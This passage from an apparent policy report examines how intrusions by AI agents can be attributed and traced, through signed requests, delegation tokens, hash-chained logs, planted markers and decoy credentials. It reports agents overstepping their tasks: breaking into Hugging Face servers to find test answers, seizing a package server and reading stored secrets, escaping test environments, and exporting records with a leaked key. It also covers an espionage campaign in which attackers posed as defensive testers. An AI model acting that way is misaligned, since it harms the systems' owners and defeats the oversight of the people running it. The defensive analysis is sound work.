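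| Choice of target | Card numbers suggest criminals, and military plans suggest spies | The target may only be a means to finish an unrelated task |

Clues such as working hours and language settings were unreliable even before AI agents, because human attackers can easily fake them. Agents can also mislead analysts without anyone intending it.

Shared coding habits show how large the effect can be. Suppose a particular way of writing scripts appears in 60 percent of one group's intrusions and 2 percent of everyone else's. Finding it makes that group 30 times as likely relative to the others. If the odds were 1 to 10 before, they rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Now suppose the habit comes from the group's AI model, and half of all other intruders start using the same model. The habit then appears in

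0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31

of the other intruders' break-ins. Finding it now makes the group only about twice as likely (0.60/0.31), which raises the probability to just 16 percent. An analyst who still used the old figures would be confident in a conclusion that was probably wrong.

Human operators still leave some traces. In the 2025 espionage campaign, they approved each move to the next stage, so the pauses between stages might reflect their working day. But a few approvals give a much weaker pattern than thousands of typed commands. The model provider can see directly when the operators sent instructions, which is another reason its records are so useful for attribution.

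An intruder's apparent motive may be the most misleading clue to who is responsible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing desk research on medical spending. If Services Australia had discovered that intrusion itself, its staff could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service, because an intruder from abroad had taken non-public files from a government health system. Analysts will need to consider from the start the hypothesis that a legitimate company caused an intrusion by accident. At Hugging Face, the agents' choice of files would have supported that hypothesis.

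### How long governments take

Naming a state publicly is a political decision as well as an analytical one. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* describes attribution as tedious but notes that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. ORF America describes public attributions as rare compared with the number of incidents. Both can be true if governments concentrate on the most serious cases.

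Officials have to decide which evidence to release. Publishing an intercepted message could convince the public but also alert the target that someone is listening. In a 2012 speech, the US defense secretary discussed an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, but he had offered no evidence connecting Iran to the attack. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers and described the victims, the stolen data and the timing in detail, but it published less technical evidence than Mandiant had 15 months earlier.

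Rid and Buchanan argue for releasing more of the findings, since other investigators can then check them and other organizations can protect themselves. Publicity can also disrupt an operation. The people behind Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, and APT1's activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report. But this works only if the operator recognizes the operation as its own. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July did not stop OpenAI's agents, because nobody at OpenAI knew the announcement was about them.

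The table shows how long official attribution took in six well-known cases, counted from the date the attack became public or, for the two cryptocurrency thefts, from the date of the theft.

| Case | Start | Official attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, data theft and destruction | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, FBI names North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry, ransomware | 12 May 2017 | 18 December 2017, White House names North Korea | 220 days |
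| NotPetya, destructive software | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, UK and US name Russia | 233 days |
| SolarWinds, espionage | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021, US names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 days |
| Bybit, cryptocurrency theft | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025, FBI names North Korea | 5 days |
| Binance, cryptocurrency theft | About 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026, FBI names North Korea | About 2 days |

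The measured time to attribution depends on which statement is counted. US agencies said on 5 January 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders were likely Russian, 23 days after the disclosure, but took another 100 days to formally name the intelligence service. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the National Security Agency had linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence, six months before the White House did so publicly. Much of the delay in such cases comes after analysts have reached a provisional answer.

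The two thefts suggest that governments can act much faster when delay is expensive. The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) reports that the FBI expected the Binance hackers to launder more of the money through services that allow rapid swaps. According to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), the FBI published a list of addresses holding the stolen funds and asked the industry to block them. Exchanges could block the addresses without knowing who controlled them, so this urgent request did not depend on the attribution being right.

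Familiarity with the attacker probably helped too. The FBI linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean campaign it had already connected to earlier thefts. In *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Radcliffe quotes a financial crime specialist who had suspected North Korea the day before the FBI's statement. In the Sony case, US agencies were reportedly already monitoring networks that North Korea might use. A government facing an unfamiliar attacker would have neither earlier attacks to compare nor monitoring already in place.

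Six famous cases can't establish a typical delay. They also leave out every attack that no government has attributed, just as dwell-time figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. For comparison, OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement. That was fast because OpenAI admitted its role, which a state that had sent the agents would have had little reason to do.

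### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Governments also attribute attacks in order to deter the next one, since a threat of retaliation works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify the right party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of this problem. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as traffic from a certain country, and uses it to estimate the probability β that a particular suspect attacked. Retaliating against that suspect pays only if

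β > 1 − y,

where y is the benefit of punishing the right party divided by the cost of punishing the wrong one. If the benefit is a quarter of the cost, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure.

A defender can err by raising a false alarm, missing an intrusion, or blaming the wrong party. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack on its voter database to the FBI, but the intruders turned out to be testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet for more than a year and blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for its broken centrifuges. In 1998, the US Defense Department at first wrongly blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks. The traffic came through Abu Dhabi, and the US sent a strike team there before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

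Suspicion of one party reduces suspicion of the others. If North Korea attacks more often, it becomes a more likely suspect in any attack, so Russia risks less by attacking. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence took advantage of this at the 2018 Winter Olympics by attacking through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, when one country becomes more aggressive, all the others therefore attack more often too.

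Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence. It always does if the defender reduces false alarms, or detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker. But it can weaken deterrence if the defender detects more attacks and misidentifies who carried out some of them.

In one example, a defender has two rivals, A and B, and retaliates only when more than 75 percent sure which one attacked. At first, the defender misses a third of A's attacks and recognizes a clear sign of B in a third of B's attacks. A uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack, and B uses half. The defender then improves its detection and catches all of A's attacks, but the newly detected ones look like B's. The sign of B is no longer clear, so the defender stops retaliating when that sign appears. B responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes B a more likely suspect in attacks that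 look like A's, so the defender can no longer be sure enough to retaliate for those either, and A also starts attacking at every opportunity.

Seeking more certainty can also backfire. Suppose a single hostile state gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation, and a defender is willing to retaliate if at least half sure that an attack occurred. An alarm goes off in 75 percent of periods with an attack and 25 percent of periods without one. Neither side can use a fixed strategy. If the defender always retaliated, the state would stop attacking and every alarm would be false, but if the defender never retaliated, the state would always attack. In equilibrium, the state attacks in a quarter of periods, which makes an alarm 50 percent likely to be real, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

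Suppose analysts learn to recognize a piece of code that only this state uses, and find it in a quarter of the state's attacks. The defender always retaliates against those attacks. But an alarm without the code becomes weaker evidence against the state, because the code might have turned up if the state were guilty. The defender now retaliates after only a third of those alarms, and the state attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

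Accidental agent intrusions would affect this model as false alarms, since an intrusion occurs but no state has attacked. Suppose they raise the rate of alarms in peaceful periods from 25 percent to 37.5 percent. An alarm is 50 percent likely to be real when

0.75p = 0.375(1 − p),

where p is the share of the time that the state attacks. This gives p = 1/3, so accidents by private companies lead the state to attack more often. To keep the state from attacking even more, the defender has to retaliate after eight of every nine alarms. In periods when the state has done nothing, the chance that it suffers retaliation anyway doubles from one in six to one in three.

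These numbers are invented, and in the model the defender must decide after a single signal. A real government can wait for more evidence, or ask the large AI developers to search their records before it accuses anyone. Such a search might have worked in the Medicare case, where OpenAI held the transcript for 54 days without knowing what it contained. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), also by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends strong retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. Accidental agent intrusions strengthen the case for restraint, because retaliation can't deter accidents.

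### When a state is legally responsible

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. International law does not make it responsible for everything its citizens and companies do.

Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation in which the wrongful acts occurred. In 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organized armed group, but the International Court kept its stricter test in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States argued that harboring terrorists was enough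 to make a state responsible. Lin notes that much of the international community agreed, but that it is uncertain whether this standard applies to groups that break into computers.

Lin also describes a scale of state involvement, adapted from the security scholar Jason Healey. A government may prohibit hacking but be unable to stop it, or it may tolerate, encourage, direct or conduct it. Conducting or directing an intrusion clearly falls under the 2001 rules. Tolerating one raises the separate question of due diligence, which is whether a state must act against harmful activity on its territory. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, the International Court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. France and the Netherlands consider this binding in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom said in 2021 that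 there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule.

Agents fit these rules in different ways depending on who runs them.

| Who runs the agent | Possible basis for state responsibility | What the victim's government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency, for spying or sabotage | The act of a state organ | That the agency ran the agent, and that the intrusion broke international law |
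| A state agency whose agent oversteps its task | Probably the same, since states answer for officials who exceed their orders | That the agent was doing official work |
| A criminal group | The state's instructions, direction or control | The state's role in that particular operation |
| A private company, by accident | Possibly due diligence | That the state knew and failed to act |

The Medicare break-in belongs in the bottom row. A due-diligence claim would probably fail because the US government could hardly have known in June about an intrusion that OpenAI itself discovered in August. Repeated incidents would make it harder for a government to say it was unaware that companies' agents sometimes break into foreign systems, but they wouldn't show that it knew about a particular break-in in time to stop it.

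Governments also disagree about how much evidence an accuser must give the public. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations. The United Kingdom's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not require a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. The legal scholar Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Lin cites, finds no specific standard of proof in international law for the use of force or self-defense. He suggests that very grave charges against a state need "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard he places between the balance of evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Even a lower standard is hard to meet, because intelligence agencies may be unwilling to reveal their sources and methods to a court.

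Lin uses a hypothetical naval incident to explain how an accused state could clear itself. A ship fires a missile at a US vessel, and the ship's government says the captain acted alone. Because states are responsible for their armed forces, that government would have to support its claim, perhaps by sharing the captain's orders, the ship's messages and recordings from the bridge. An agent's transcript could serve the same purpose. The victim could check the transcript's commands and timestamps against its own telemetry, so a wholly invented transcript would be easy to expose.

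Even a genuine transcript might not show whether the operator was honest about the agent's task. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, so the recorded instructions described legitimate work. A state could likewise give a spying agent an innocent-looking task and call the intrusion an accident if the victim noticed it.

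## Identifiers and signed requests for agents

Tracing would be much easier if an agent's requests included the name of the organization running it. The freight company in the invented case waited ten days to learn whose agent had logged in. If its login records had contained a reliable name, it could have found out on the day it recognized the intrusion.

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that others can check and link to a responsible party. It should identify a single agent, since a company may run thousands at once on the same model. The responsible party should be able to stop that agent and explain what it was doing. Other people's agents must not be able to use the label, and a website that has never dealt with the company must still be able to check it.

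The labels that websites already record are not enough to identify who is running an agent. A visiting program gives its name in the User-Agent field, but it can enter any name. An IP address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to one customer after another. An access key identifies a customer more reliably, but usually only to the service that issued it.

### Proposals for agent identifiers

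*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. The ID contains a unique string and can link to information such as safety documents or earlier incidents. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested identifiers that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it.

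An ID can also record which instance started which. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates many sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police use the links in the IDs to find the original agent and its user. The police could instead trace IP addresses through internet providers, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

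An attacker could alter an agent's ID in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. To prevent copying, the company has to tie the ID to each message.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could avoid IDs by choosing a company that doesn't issue them, or by running the agents without any company's help. A user could also break the link between two instances by pasting the text of one into the other. If attackers misused IDs, investigators who relied on them too heavily could accuse innocent people, so the paper advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. It recommends limited experiments in which services still admit agents without an ID.

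*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan co-wrote, adds that an ID would let a service act against one harmful agent without blocking the rest. But attackers could steal the ID or use it to single out particular agents and their users.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building on the standards that websites already use for logins, so that other parties can check what a person has allowed an agent to do. It acknowledges that the identifiers in those standards are mostly local, which means that "client 4071" identifies a program only to the login service that assigned the number. The paper suggests linking local identifiers to global ones, which would work anywhere on the internet, so that an agent's home organization can confirm to outsiders that the agent exists.

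### A signed request, step by step

The most developed scheme for the web is Web Bot Auth, which uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing messages in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request web pages. The scheme's current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

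The scheme relies on pairs of keys. The research firm in the invented case would keep a private key secret and publish the matching public key in a directory at a fixed location on its domain. Its agent's software would use the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce a new one.

Suppose the agent requests a page of prices at noon UTC on 2 March 2026. The request could look like this, with the long codes shortened and the "https" prefix left off the directory's address:

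```
GET /prices/rotterdam HTTP/1.1
Host: freight.example
Signature-Agent: sig="research.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1772452800;expires=1772452860;
    keyid="Zp4T...x8w";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k3Jx...Qg==:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the freight company can find the public key |
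| "@method", "@authority", "@path" | The signature covers the type of request, the site's name and the page |
| created, expires | The signature is valid for 60 seconds from noon |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the key, for finding the right one in the directory |
| tag | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and not some other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The freight company's server reads the domain in Signature-Agent and fetches the directory. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint, reassembles the signed parts of the request and checks the signature against them. It also checks the expiry time. If both checks pass, it can log the directory's address and allow, slow down or block requests from that source. It keeps a copy of the directory so that it doesn't have to fetch it again for later requests.

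A signature that fails the check is invalid. If the directory is offline, the check cannot be completed and the request is unverified. Under the draft, sites are not to treat this as evidence for or against the sender.

The parts of a request that an agent signs determine what a thief could do with a copy. The draft allows a signature to cover only the site's name and the directory's address, and recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A thief could use such a signature for any page on that site for up to a day. In the example, a thief could only request the same page again within the minute. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare advises an expiry of about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before.

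Sites must also record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, an intruder could sign with a key from its own directory while naming the research firm's domain, and the site would attribute the intrusion to the firm. The firm could do nothing about this, because the site would never have checked the firm's directory.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. According to the draft, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A victim would know whom to call if the signature led to OpenAI's own domain, but would learn very little if it led to a domain registered the day before under a false name.

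The signature may not identify a single agent either. If a company signs all its agents' requests with one key, it has to search its own records for the request to find which agent sent it. The draft lets a company include other fields in the signature, so it could add a run number that identifies the right transcript.

If somebody steals a private key, the owner can remove the matching public key from the directory, but sites may accept the old key until they refresh their copies. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep copies for a day. Companies also replace keys routinely, so a site that wants to use a signature as evidence months later should save the public key along with the signed parts of the request.

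### Recording who an agent acts for

A signature doesn't show whether anyone gave the agent permission. Websites usually check permission with access tokens. Under OAuth, the most common standard, a person can give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person approves the access at a login service, which issues a token for the program to present with its requests.

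Suppose user B at the research firm has an account with the freight company and lets agent A read prices. The token could contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "login.freight.example",
  "sub": "user-B",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A" },
  "aud": "prices.freight.example",
  "scope": "prices:read",
  "exp": 1772456400
}
```

The login service ("iss") issues a token showing that agent A ("act") is acting for user B ("sub"). The token works only at the price database ("aud"), only for reading prices ("scope"), and only until one o'clock ("exp"). The login service signs the token, so the agent can't give itself more rights. If the agent tried to delete a record, the database would reject the request, and its log could show both A and B.

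The record is harder to preserve when A asks agent C, at a customs-data company, to fetch the prices. If A hands over its token, C gets all of A's rights and the log attributes C's work to A. If C uses its own account with the freight company, the log shows C but not A or B.

A third method, called token exchange, keeps the whole chain. The login service accepts A's token and issues a new one that names C as the current agent, with A recorded inside it:

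```
"act": { "sub": "agent-C", "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } }
```

The new token can also carry fewer rights than the old one. But the login service has to recognize C or trust the customs-data company to vouch for it. If "Agent-C" is a local identifier rather than a global one, it may mean nothing outside that company. Without an agreement between the companies, the record breaks off between them, and investigators again have to ask each organization in turn.

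Web Bot Auth signatures don't show that an agent authorized another service to act for it. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser, and both sign the request. The browser's signature covers the agent's, which shows only that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. The draft leaves delegation to later standards.

The record is easier to keep within one organization. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how companies can treat agents like other running programs, issuing each one a certificate and recording its owner in a register. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link to its parent. This could have helped with OpenAI's package server, where many test runs shared one credential.

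### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the protocol as its draft on 1 September 2026. The protocol is not yet a finished standard, but companies already use it.

Work on delegation is less advanced. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, agent identity came up in two existing working groups and in an exploratory session on delegation and tracing.

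In February 2026, the cybersecurity center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a demonstration using existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard that the OpenID Foundation maintains. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but the project was still at the planning stage in November. The first phase will cover agents inside a company and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is a sensible place to start, but it excludes cases where a victim faces somebody else's agent.

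Several large companies already sign some agent requests. Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Google's agent and an Amazon service that runs browsers for other companies' agents. Google signs only some requests, calls its signing experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses. Amazon signs with its own key, so a victim would learn that the agent used Amazon's service but not which customer ran it. Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers.

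Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. The security firm DataDome noticed the signatures, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). DataDome still sees only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta and gives no percentage.

No large filtering company appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching the sites Cloudflare serves is automated, but this figure includes all bots, signed or not. According to the IETF draft, most HTTP requests carry no signature.

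The agents in the known incidents also weren't public products, whose requests companies have started to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing the agents internally, and in several cases had not meant them to reach the internet. A company could sign every request from its public products and still leave requests from its internal agents unsigned.

### Testing identifiers against the known intrusions

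The table assumes that the source organization's usual web tools sign every request and that the victim keeps the signatures.

| Case | How the agents reached the victim | Signature at the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Apparently through ordinary web access | Yes |
| German wiki | Through rented servers and Tor | Yes, if these only forwarded the requests |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Over a connection left open by mistake | Probably not |
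| Hugging Face accounts, May | Partly through OpenAI's web cache | Only if the cache signed too |
| Hugging Face's servers, July | Through a relay, with stolen credentials | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Through tools that the attackers controlled | No |

Signing works best for an agent that oversteps its task while using its normal connection. If OpenAI had signed the Medicare agent's requests, Services Australia could have identified the company within minutes of noticing the intrusion. OpenAI could then have used the address and time of a request to find the right transcript.

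Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it first, as Anthropic did with its incidents, so the victims had nothing to trace. A signature would not have shortened the 84 days of dwell time unless the agency had also used it for detection, for example with a rule that raises an alert when a request signed by an AI company returns a non-public file. Such requests should be rare on a public statistics site, so the rule would probably cause few false alarms, and it might have caught the agent on the first day.

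Tor hid the agents' origin from the German wiki's moderator, but it passes on the request itself, including any signature in it. If the agents had signed their requests, the moderator could have learned on 2 June that the spam came from OpenAI, 19 days before OpenAI's first known visit. The agents' account names already referred to OpenAI, but a signature would have been much harder to fake. However, the wiki would have needed software that records and checks signatures, which is a lot to expect of a 25-year-old site with almost no visitors.

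Signing is much less useful when an agent takes an unintended route. The requests that broke into Hugging Face's servers came from an application on Modal that created them itself, so they would not have carried any signature from OpenAI. Web Bot Auth also covers only HTTP, so an agent could scan a network or log in to a server in many ways that carry no signature. A company that installed the malicious package from Anthropic's test would have seen a download from PyPI, regardless of who had signed the upload.

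A source organization could cover more routes by signing requests at its gateway, the last machine its traffic passes through before reaching the internet. Gateway signatures would have identified OpenAI as the source when its agents misused exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, more than six weeks before the July break-in. In July, they could have shortened the trace from the relay, because a signature in the logs of the application on Modal could have identified OpenAI directly.

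The gateway would have to block any traffic it can't sign, including encrypted connections it can't read, because an agent could send unsigned requests through them. The signing key must also be out of the agents' reach, since OpenAI's agents took control of its package server and later read 956 stored secrets. These requirements are demanding, but a company that can block all unsigned traffic can also block most traffic to places an agent has no reason to visit. Preventing an intrusion that way would be more useful than signing its requests.

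Websites could instead reject unsigned requests, but people's browsers don't sign theirs, so a public site that did this would shut out its human visitors. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside a person's logged-in browser session and may look exactly like that person. A site could require signatures only where it expects software, such as for automated uploads. But a criminal could set up a new domain and sign requests with it, so the site would also have to decide which domains to trust.

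Most access tokens work for anyone who has a copy, as the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials did. A service can instead tie a token to a private key and accept it only in requests signed with that key. A token leaked without its key would then be useless, so this measure would prevent misuse rather than trace it. It would also make tokens less convenient for people who paste them into small programs.

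### Objections to identifiers

Signed requests tell websites more about the people behind agents. Chan and colleagues warn that sites could use IDs to track a person's agent across the web, much as they track browsers with cookies. Governments could also force a company to reveal which user an ID belongs to, or thieves could steal the records linking IDs to users. Flanagan asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for.

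One option is to identify only the company and keep the user's name in the company's records. The IETF draft advises against tying a key to an individual and suggests tying it to a company or role instead. The victim can then ask the company to look up the user, which is enough for tracing if the company answers and has kept its logs.

The drawback is that a site can't tell a company's good customers from its bad ones. Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account without revealing whose it is. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use it to act against a single abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The code could also help an investigator by speeding up the company's search for the right account. But if a company gave every site the same code for a user, the sites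 could compare their records and track that user.

Cloudflare also promotes anonymous credentials, which let a visitor prove something, such as good standing with a service, without revealing its identity. They protect privacy better, but they would be of little use to a victim trying to find the source of an intrusion, because they hide the visitor from investigators too.

Signing requests adds a manageable amount of work. Each signature takes some computing to make and check, and the first request from a new source has to wait while the site fetches the key. A site can reduce the work by checking one signature and then issuing a temporary pass, though somebody could steal the pass. It also has to limit how it fetches keys, because an attacker could name a directory that sends endless data or points to a machine inside the site's own network. Small sites can leave all this to a filtering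 company such as Akamai, which checks signatures before requests reach its customers' servers.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to how Cloudflare chooses its list of recommended signers. Operators have to apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and they can drop off the list if their traffic falls too low. A small developer's agent might therefore sign every request correctly and still be blocked on many sites.

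Under the protocol, anyone with a domain can publish a key without needing approval, and any site can check it. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard card on which operators can state their identity, purpose and expected traffic, so that sites could look up signers themselves. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, as a model for people who run their own agents.

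A drawback of this openness is that criminals can publish keys as easily as anyone else. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects more generally that a site can't decide whether to admit a visitor from identity alone. This is a good argument against admitting every signed agent, but it matters less for tracing. A victim can log signatures from all agents, including those it blocks, and look up a name after an intrusion without an approved list.

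## Tracing agents that carry no identifier

Signed requests would not have identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, and criminals have no reason to sign their requests. Without signatures, investigators need records that someone keeps anyway, or marks that an agent picks up or leaves behind as it works.

### Logs that reveal later changes

The source organization keeps a provenance record, a tamper-evident log of which agent did what, for whom and with which permissions. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every entry name the chain of people and agents behind an action, the agent that planned it, the agent that carried it out, the tool used and the authority for using it. To be useful for tracing, the log must also include the time and destination of every outgoing connection.

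Software can link the entries with hashes. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes each entry's hash from its contents, its number and the previous entry's hash. The table applies this to the research firm's agent in the invented case, using four-character codes instead of real 64-character hashes.

| Entry | Time, 2 March | Action | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Reads a public code file | 0000 | 7c1e |
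| 2 | 14:03:45 | Logs in to the freight company's database | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 14:04:20 | Reads 48,000 rows of prices | b94a | 20f7 |

Suppose an employee later rewrites entry 2 as a login to the research firm's own database. A checking program recomputes the entry's hash, gets 5d38 instead of b94a and reports a break at entry 2. If the employee also replaces b94a with 5d38, the break moves to entry 3, which still lists b94a as the previous hash. The employee then has to correct that value and recompute entry 3's own hash, which becomes e613.

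The log is now consistent again, so nobody could discover the change from the log alone. But if the firm had given the hash 20f7 to an outsider on 2 March, the outsider could see that the log no longer produces it. A firm that deposits its latest hash with an outsider once a day can therefore secretly rewrite only the entries since the last deposit.

Hashes can't reveal an action that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The source organization should therefore log connections at a gateway that the agent can't control. Otherwise an agent could take over the machine keeping the log, as OpenAI's agents took over the package server, and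 omit its own actions.

Incomplete logs matter most when a company wants to deny responsibility. One matching entry is enough to confirm that a request came from its agent, but ruling the agent out takes a log of every route to the internet. That includes routes left open unintentionally, like the connection Anthropic's test agents used to get out.

### Asking "was this request yours?"

A victim and a possible source can compare evidence without showing each other their logs. For example, the freight company's database could attach a random reference number to every reply. If the agent's model reads a reply, the number ends up in the transcript. The freight company can then ask the research firm, or a model provider, whether that number appeared in any agent's input between 14:04 and 14:05 on 2 March. This exchange reveals neither the freight company's prices nor anything about other customers.

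The victim can send only a hash of the number, which the other company compares with hashes of the numbers in its own records. Hashing hides a value only if it is long and random. IPv4, the older internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone could hash them all and find the match.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for model providers. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in content that the agent will read. It then asks providers to search for the marker in their logs from a short period around the time the agent read it. The provider that finds a match can suspend the account, or disclose the customer's name through the usual legal process.

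Because the marker travels back through every relay to the model, investigators don't have to question each intermediary in turn. A victim may not need to plant a marker in advance, because any long piece of text that was unique at the time will do. In July, if Hugging Face had known to ask OpenAI, a distinctive string from one of Hugging Face's replies might have led OpenAI to the right transcript the same day.

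Random codes work almost perfectly when an operator isn't trying to evade the search. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes don't reach it, for example when the agent's software summarizes a page before the model reads it.

A criminal can rewrite everything before it reaches the model, so the researchers used properties of the content, such as a page's layout, purpose and style. The investigator secretly picks five properties from a list of about 30 and works them into the content. The provider then looks for sessions with at least three or four of the five. In the table, "targeted rewriting" means the criminal knows the whole list but not which five the investigator picked.

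| Type of agent | Found without rewriting | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting also makes the agent worse at hacking. In a separate test with six properties, targeted rewriting cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

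False matches are a bigger problem. If 10,000 sessions were active at the time, a false-match rate of 3.6 percent would produce 360 matches to innocent sessions. That rate is rough, since it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. Investigators could use such a list to decide which accounts to examine, but it wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse anyone. The method also works only if the provider keeps its customers' text, and it can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines.

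### Planted credentials

A company can leave a fake password or key where an intruder is likely to look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt raises an alert. If the company plants a different key in each place, the alert also shows where the intruder found the key. Suppose the freight company puts one key on a staff website and another on a file server on 1 March, and somebody tries the second key on 4 March. Staff then know that the intruder has read the file server within the past three days.

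The idea is much older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) recounts how Juels and Rivest proposed mixing fake passwords into a company's password database, so that a thief who cracked the file could not tell which were real.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested planted keys on AI agents. In two exploratory sessions, an agent had access to decoys and a page that leaked a real key. It ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records within six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a different model and put the planted key on the page that had leaked the real one.

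| Condition | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the system cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page offers a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, and planting a key also made it possible to detect the attempt. In a separate trial with several agents, three used a planted key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. Such short dwell times may not hold in practice, because these were small models attacking a single mock system, and in the 60 sessions the instructions told them where to look.

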